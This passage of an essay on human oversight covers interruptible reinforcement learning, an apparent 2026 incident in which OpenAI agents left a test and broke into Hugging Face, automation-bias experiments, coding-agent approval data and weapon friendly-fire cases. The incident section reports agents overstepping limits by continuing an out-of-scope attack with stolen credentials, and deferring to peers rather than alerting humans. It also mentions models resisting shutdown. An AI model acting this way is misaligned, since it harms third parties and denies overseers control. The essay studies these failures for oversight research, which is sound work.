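Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot does take next, even if a person forced it. Without discounting, Q-learning's estimate for a trip outside stays at 10, while Sarsa's falls to 5, below the 6 for sorting. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change, calculating its target from an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

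The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action, so while it is learning it must sometimes ignore the button. On one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the robot would ignore up to 14% of presses at step 1,000 and up to 7% at step one million. A smaller constant reduces those figures. A robot that has finished learning can obey every press, but one that is still learning this way should not be used on a live target.

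The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get back from any situation to any other, which is not true once it has deleted a database. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values, can easily have the property. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses methods of that kind.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that people can interrupt separately. Stops announced in advance remain a separate problem, because an agent that knows it will halt at 2 a.m. should tidy up beforehand and so has to take the stop into account. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

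### Persistence without an accepted exit

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A related problem arises when agents have no accepted way to give up. There is more detailed evidence about this problem from the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face.

The test, ExploitGym, asked agents to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used during the break-in. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task there as a given solved one.

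The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reports that the longer the company let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its test environment and end up on the message board. OpenAI had already met the problem elsewhere. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form with closer monitoring and more control for users.

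If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including an honest report that the task is impossible, scores 0, an agent on an impossible task loses nothing by trying a forbidden route with a 1% chance of success. If the honest report scored 0.3 instead, the forbidden route would need a better than 30% chance of success to score better on average. Too much credit for the report would lead agents to abandon tasks that are merely hard, which is the same problem as setting the reward for being stopped too high.

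OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not yet shown how well this works on tasks as hard as ExploitGym's.

### What the agents wrote about limits and about asking

The agents could have asked a person whether to continue. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked for signs that any had considered asking. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

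The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. These doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

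Across all the transcripts, the search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as a suitable authority.

OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In off-switch game terms, the first agent deferred, but to a peer that knew no more than it did about what OpenAI wanted. Deferring to a peer could also prevent harm. When one agent asked the board whether it might email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

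These findings call for some caution because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Nearly all the transcripts also came from agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so any that stopped quietly or reported a problem before finding the board would be missing.

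The instructions and software a model runs with seem to matter as well as the model itself. When OpenAI later reran such tests with the instructions and software its customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In another of the 2026 incidents, a Claude model stopped on its own.

Giving the agents a way to ask people would remove one of their reasons for not asking, but somebody would have to answer. At five minutes per answer, one person would have needed 100 hours to answer one question from each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. An operator who rushed would make more mistakes, and each time she wrongly stopped a good action, the agents would have less reason to ask her again.

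## Experiments and usage data on human intervention

In the off-switch game, an agent's reason to defer depends on how often the human is wrong, a rate the game does not specify. Psychologists were measuring such rates long before language models existed, mostly by having people watch screens for rare events. Newer studies put people in charge of simulated drones and real coding agents. The share of errors that got past them ranges from under a tenth to more than four fifths and depends heavily on the details of the task.

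### How attention falls during a watch

In a standard vigilance experiment, participants watch a dull display for a faint signal. Their detection rate drops, mostly within the first 20 to 30 minutes. Sceptics have long doubted that the same drop occurs in real jobs, where people take breaks and move between tasks.

Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested something closer to a weapon operator's work by having 131 students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The harder of the two main tasks was approving strikes. Each photograph showed as many as seven tanks, friendly and hostile, which differed only slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. Software marked the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule it. The software was right 60% of the time for about half of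 the students and 87% for the rest.

The table shows the change in accuracy on strike decisions from the first 15 minutes, as an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Minutes into the watch | Software right 60% of the time | Software right 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| 30–45 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 |
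| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 |
| 105–120 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

Each student got only seven to nine of these pictures every 15 minutes, so individual rows are noisy, and the early dip in the right-hand column may just be students getting used to the task, but the overall trend is clear enough. With the poor software, accuracy held for about 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. On the easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, accuracy mostly held up in the second hour.

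These students stayed attentive for longer than laboratory studies would suggest. Wohleber et al. think their attention recovered late in the task because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the ends of their routes. Someone watching an agent that may run for another five hours, or another fifteen, would not have an approaching finish to revive their attention.

On the strike task, students relied on the software less as they tired, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. They agreed with it more often than was warranted at the start and too rarely by the end. They also let more pictures expire unopened after the first 45 minutes. A tired operator may therefore skip decisions and ignore good advice rather than approve everything. Personality tests did not predict which students would do well, so an employer could not have used them to select operators.

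### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alarm went off (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes the bias to attention, an explanation that was one of the theories Wohleber et al. set out to test. People with too much to do stop monitoring systems that seem not to need it, as reliable ones do. Both lightly and heavily automated aids produce the bias.

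Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of those ten rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, well tested or still in training, and right or wrong.

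People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, and that more knowledge corrects this.

That may be right, but the differences are small, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. People got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

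Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to differ from the public on this task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this by giving the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages seem to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. For rounds where it was wrong, the statistical model's estimates are about 8% and 18%.

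The cadets' training may well have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but other differences between the groups could also explain the gap in bias. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%, although the gap remained in a model that adjusted for this. They also took the test three years after the civilians did and earned bonus course points for taking part.

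Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of good automated advice. By the paper's count, cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. This rate probably overstates their distrust, because advice counted as followed only if the person switched their answer. The paper's total of 1,592 civilian trials is close to the number of easier rounds in which civilians got any AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions = 1,560), which suggests that the total includes all of those rounds. If so, the 45% includes people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to switch.

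Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better agents may thus get worse supervision. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of its steps and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 4% of steps. If a better agent errs in 1% of its steps and its more relaxed supervisor catches 20% of the errors, uncaught errors remain in 0.8% of steps. The operation is safer overall, but the supervisor contributes very little to that and will be out of practice when the agent makes a serious mistake.

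### Consent and veto with simulated weapons

Controllers of the US Navy's newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can give a missile a new target. Work on their control screen included a trial of a computer aid for this decision, which gave an early warning of potential automation bias with weapons. Giving the computer more of the decision did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared four levels of automation in a simulated air raid. Twelve people, nine of them air force officers or trainee officers, each supervised four armed drones through two half-hour sessions in which the orders kept changing. In three of the groups, the operator had to tell each drone when to arm and fire. In the fourth, the software armed and fired automatically unless the operator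 vetoed it within 30 seconds.

The veto group did best on several measures and left its drones waiting the least, but it also destroyed more friendly targets. Although the overall score included a heavy penalty for firing on forbidden targets, an operator could make this mistake, the most serious kind, and still score well. An average score is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much autonomy to give a weapon.

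With only three people in each group, the experiment can't show how large the effect is. The effect may occur because operators don't notice when they need to act. Mitchell and colleagues found that operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the time drones spent waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. An operator who hasn't noticed that a target is now forbidden won't use a veto, however long the countdown is.

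One group had software that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, but that group did worst when the orders changed often. The display apparently led people to rearrange the schedule for all four drones when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes.

Air traffic controllers who are supposed to intervene only in exceptional cases have little to justify stepping in early, but if they wait until a problem is obvious, they have to take over in the middle of it.

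### Supervising coding agents

Programmers were among the first to supervise language-model agents every day. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed programmers about supervising agents. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while the agent worked.

In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite being wrong in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. A faulty billing program is much less serious than a runaway intrusion, but the supervisor faces a similar difficulty because everything on the screen looks fine.

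In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. Their confidence barely predicted whether they had succeeded. They handed over code with a hidden fault 43 times, and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Asking an operator "are you sure?" would therefore reveal almost nothing. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. The sixteen people who caught one hidden fault and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Tasks where people fixed the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. People also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they fixed the fault, presumably because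 they were reading or thinking, so a supervisor who is doing the job well may look idle. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably indicate whether someone had caught the fault.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for intrusions, the best supervisor for a cyber agent is someone who could carry out the operation by hand.

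*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that operate a computer through its screen, on web pages designed to manipulate users. Human oversight helped, but people often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll down and read the terms and conditions, and not because they had spotted the trick. This is encouraging for stop orders because an operator can prevent a harm without understanding it. But supervising took a lot of mental effort. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing some of the actions.

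### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

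Only 143 of them refused, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each command instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it let through, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Even if reviewers' errors were independent, three approval gates with reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would together catch only 1 − 0.864³, or about 35%.

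Real operators may do better than these testers, because the code wasn't the testers' own and approving a bad command did them no harm. They could also do worse, because the planted command was obviously dangerous, while the harmful step in an intrusion may look routine. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The difference could reflect approval fatigue, but the people who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

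Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own setting, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed that auto mode is better than making people click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. This concern applies quite strongly to offensive operations, because an agent inside another organisation's network continually reads that organisation's files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes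 changes to live systems. Given the 13.6% result, it seems doubtful that an ordinary permission prompt is good enough for that.

### What approval and interruption rates can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, and the test with the dangerous command suggests it is right, though the approval rate alone doesn't show this. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, which is more than real users do, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Telling those two reviewers apart by their approval rates would take thousands of requests, but a few dozen planted dangerous commands would be enough.

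Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, but this rate is just as ambiguous. People may think harder about a plan than about a command, which would be a good reason to put approval gates between stages. Or they may just have wanted something different, since asking for another plan takes little effort.

Stopping good actions also reduces the value of oversight in the off-switch game. In the example from that game, where the action is worth +10 or −20, a human who allows 86.4% of bad actions gives the robot a reason to defer only if she stops fewer than about 3% of the good ones. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, but this match is not meaningful, because the payoffs were invented and the 86.4% rate comes from different people. Still, a reviewer who misses this many bad actions can stop very few good ones before the robot has no reason to defer to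 her.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People seem to give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience with it. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

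Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which makes sense. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, but once they stop approving, interrupting is their only way to step in. In the terms used for weapons, these users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, notes that part of the change may also be users adjusting the settings to their preferences, since Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

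The interruption rate counts every interruption equally, whether the user is asking for a different font or stopping the agent from deleting a database, so it doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments.

Stepping in also takes time for someone who wasn't paying attention. In driving simulators, people typically need a few seconds to take back the wheel from an automated car, and Wohleber et al. cite studies in which they were still less alert afterward. A driver can see most of what matters by looking at the road, and already knows how to steer and brake. The operator of a cyber agent has to reconstruct what it did over several hours on machines she cannot see, which took the analyst in the bank example half an hour, so the driving figure is a poor guide to how long she would need. It is a better guide for someone watching live video from a drone, though she may also need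 to find out whose vehicle is on the screen.

### What improves detection

In a 2005 experiment that Wohleber et al. describe, people watched for warnings of threats to a simulated drone and became worse at detecting them within about half an hour. The decline disappeared in a 2007 follow-up by Parsons, Warm and colleagues, which let participants use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected. An operator who regularly steers an agent, for instance by choosing its next machine from a shortlist, might stay alert for longer than one who only watches it.

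**Seeing one's own mistakes**

The programmers' success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks. But every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one ordinary task came in between. If this holds up, a visible failure keeps people careful for about one task. But with only 11 cases, the true rate after a gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. Over the whole experiment, participants did no better on hidden faults after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

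**Planted tests.** If failures sharpen attention only briefly, an organisation could supply them regularly by planting fake dangerous requests. As in Anthropic's test, it would change only the text that the reviewer reads. With one plant in every 50 requests, an operator who answers 200 requests a day would get four chances daily to refuse a dangerous one, even if a real danger came up once a year. Her results would also show how well she reviews. If she caught 80 of 100 plants, her true detection rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. Researchers have so far used plants to measure detection, and there is no good evidence that regular plants improve it. An operator who expects tests may also mistake a real emergency for one.

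If approval fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, a classifier that handles routine commands would help by sending the operator fewer requests and so tiring her less. But the remaining requests would be the ones the classifier couldn't settle, and the testers did especially badly on commands that the classifier had got wrong. The operator would need more time and information for each request than a permission prompt provides.

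Students in the drone study made better strike decisions and reported a lower workload when the software was more reliable. They also depended on it much more. More reliable software is the easiest improvement to buy, but an organisation that buys it should expect people to find the remaining errors harder to catch.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies tested how a supervisor handles gradual escalation or a change of shift. The drone watch lasted two hours, the aircraft questions took seconds, and each task in the programming study was separate from the one before. An intrusion can go on for days, with each step only slightly worse than the last, and a supervisor who takes over partway through knows the operation only from a log or a summary.

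The agents in these studies also did not try to persuade people. The dangerous command in Anthropic's study appeared in plain text, with no explanation of why it was necessary. An agent that benefits from finishing its task could describe a risky step in the most favourable terms, and a tired reviewer might welcome the explanation.

Experiments with little at stake also can't measure how much the consequences of stopping deter people. A student who refuses a simulated strike loses a few points at most, but an operator who halts a real operation may waste weeks of preparation and have to justify the decision to a superior.

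A security firm could test much of this without attacking anyone. Several teams could work in shifts for a week, supervising the same scripted agent on a practice network. On the fourth day, the agent would gradually start to exceed its instructions. The firm would record when each team first noticed, when it stopped the agent, and how often other teams stopped an agent that had done nothing wrong.

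## Weapon operators in combat

When an automated or computer-aided weapon kills the wrong people, armed forces usually investigate, and the best inquiries reconstruct what each operator saw and did, sometimes to the second. The operators in these cases often believed that they or their comrades could die if they hesitated.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies the objects its radar detects. The operators' screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The operators sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

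The computer only classified the target and the crew launched the missile, so a human was in the loop. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area.

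The Patriot crew broke no rules of engagement, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery had also successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal, which gave the crew a recent reason to trust the system.

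The computer was wrong because its definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted that definition. The board thought the definition should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's equipment for answering queries had also failed, probably from a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, simpler kind of query, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

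This looks like automation bias, though the crew had very little to check the computer's classification against. Even their query was not an independent check. The computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria, so the silence made the classification seem better supported than it was.

The second shootdown killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriots fired on one aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile and another classified as a ballistic missile, so White's must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret, and the public summary does not give the battery's mode or how long its crew had to respond. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery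 for an enemy one and fired on it.

The board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. In 30 days of war, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile. Software that mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile would have produced about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones, but a crew trained for mass attacks would expect nearly every alarm to be real.

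An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that the officers had also lost some of their ability to keep track of the aircraft around them after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, stopping at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Operators who wait for more evidence about every target will sometimes wait too long to stop a real missile. Giving the operators more control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators also had new information, such as a wider picture of the airspace, or permission to use more of the minute available.

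### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with some 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so people had to do that. People also had to authorise the attack and turn the firing key.

The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks in the control room. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, and the crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. An operator then picked up an identification code associated with those F-14s, but only once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding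 the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) suggests that the code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield. The operator had aimed his query at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner after take-off.

From then on, most of the control room treated the track as an F-14. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship's data tapes later allowed investigators to compare what the crew believed with what Aegis had recorded:

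| | What crew members reported or recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to F-14s | Only the code the airport had assigned to the airliner |
| Height shortly before firing | About 7,800 feet | About 12,000 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The reports of a descent came mainly from a sailor who feared that the gunfight would distract his superiors, so he called out the aircraft's range and height whenever the internal circuit was free. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, concluded that the sailor could not have been reading the height from his display. Navy medical experts thought that stress and his conviction that the aircraft was an F-14 had distorted his perception. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports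 on without looking at his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles, where the ship's defences became less effective. That was too little time for a long discussion but enough to read a number on a screen, which takes a second or two. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show height, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into a way for them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

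Firing also took several deliberate steps, but none gave anyone a reason to reconsider. One operator pressed a button about 20 times to request guidance for the missiles before another had completed the authorisation. The second operator pressed "engage" repeatedly, although the system was prompting him to select a weapon first. Such steps can catch an accidental press, but they don't correct a mistaken belief because none of them requires anyone to look at the evidence again.

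The investigation cleared the crew of negligence and found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. It also concluded that he might not have fired if he had used the system's data alone. The chairman thought the reported descent was unlikely to have settled the decision by itself, whereas Crist, another senior reviewer, thought the last report might have been pivotal. The American military was judging its own people, so its verdict on blame deserves some caution. The findings about the data are more convincing because they come from recordings and count against the crew.

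The Vincennes crew therefore misjudged the situation even though their computer was largely accurate, and following it might have saved the airliner. The Tornado would probably have survived if the operators who fired on it had doubted their computer a little longer. General advice to trust the equipment more, or to trust it less, would have helped prevent one of these mistakes but made the other more likely.

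### Lavender and the 20-second check

Air-defence crews have little time to decide because something is flying towards them. People approving a list of bombing targets usually have more time, unless their commanders want the list finished quickly.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants to be killed. According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that humans acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. +972 Magazine notes that these were not fully autonomous weapons, but if its account is right, the human in the loop checked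 almost nothing.

The account comes from six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. The Guardian's report relied on the same sources, so it does not independently confirm the account. The Israeli military says the computer's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, as summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, the military also denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. No public inquiry has settled the matter, but both sides could be partly right if the rules required an examination that some officers skipped.

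The reported check of each target's sex would have been weak even if everyone had performed it perfectly, because a person's sex is almost no evidence of whether they are a militant. The Inquirer gives Lavender's reported error rate as 10%, with mistakes such as marking a man who had the same name as a militant. If 10 of every 100 people on a list are there by mistake and one of those ten is a woman, removing her lowers the error rate only to 9.1% (9 of 99). The students who judged simulated drone strikes also had 20 seconds for each decision, but the photograph they saw contained the information they needed to find the answer.

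Reviewing the lists properly would have taken a lot of work, but it was possible. At half an hour each, 30,000 names would take 15,000 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. If the 20-second figure is accurate, it reflects what commanders wanted more than any technical limit.

### AI-aided targeting in the Iran war

The American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used AI more than any earlier US conflict, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). The central system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose and assign targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

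Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and no good evidence contradicts him on who gives the final approval. But the pace of strikes raises doubts about how carefully anyone could review each target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 after a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September. The average pace is weak evidence about any one decision, though, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many reviewers can work at once.

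The best-documented failure is the destruction of a primary school in Minab on the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the American target database still listed the site as military.

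The newspaper's account of what went wrong comes largely from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described outdated intelligence, hurried planning and too much reliance on Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relies on former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list. The claims differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them:

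| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The site was recognisable as a school | Commercial satellite images show separating walls by 2017 and play markings in 2018, and the school had its own website |
| American missiles hit it | Officials in the Pentagon inquiry say so, and UN investigators attribute the strike to the US, which has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated information | Unnamed officials only; Palantir says that finding such deficiencies is not its responsibility |
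| Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| An AI error turned the school into a target | No public evidence; both newspaper accounts trace the error to old intelligence |

The Pentagon has documents that could settle several of these points. In October, officials were planning to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

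The two accounts of the cause are compatible. People left the old classification in the database, and other people relied on software that had not been built to check it. It is unclear whether a slower review would have caught the error. Albergotti points out that reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. An independent review might have done better, but the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from those teams had examined the site.

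There was far more time to intervene than in the air-defence cases. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019, nearly seven years before the strike, and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Any official with the authority to remove the target could have done so at any point during that time, but the warning never reached any of them.

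Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found some. This seems a good use of software, as long as staff do not come to expect it to find every outdated record. So far, faster targeting has not clearly made strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the US introduced it. The rise could have other causes, such as changes in where and how often the US attacked.

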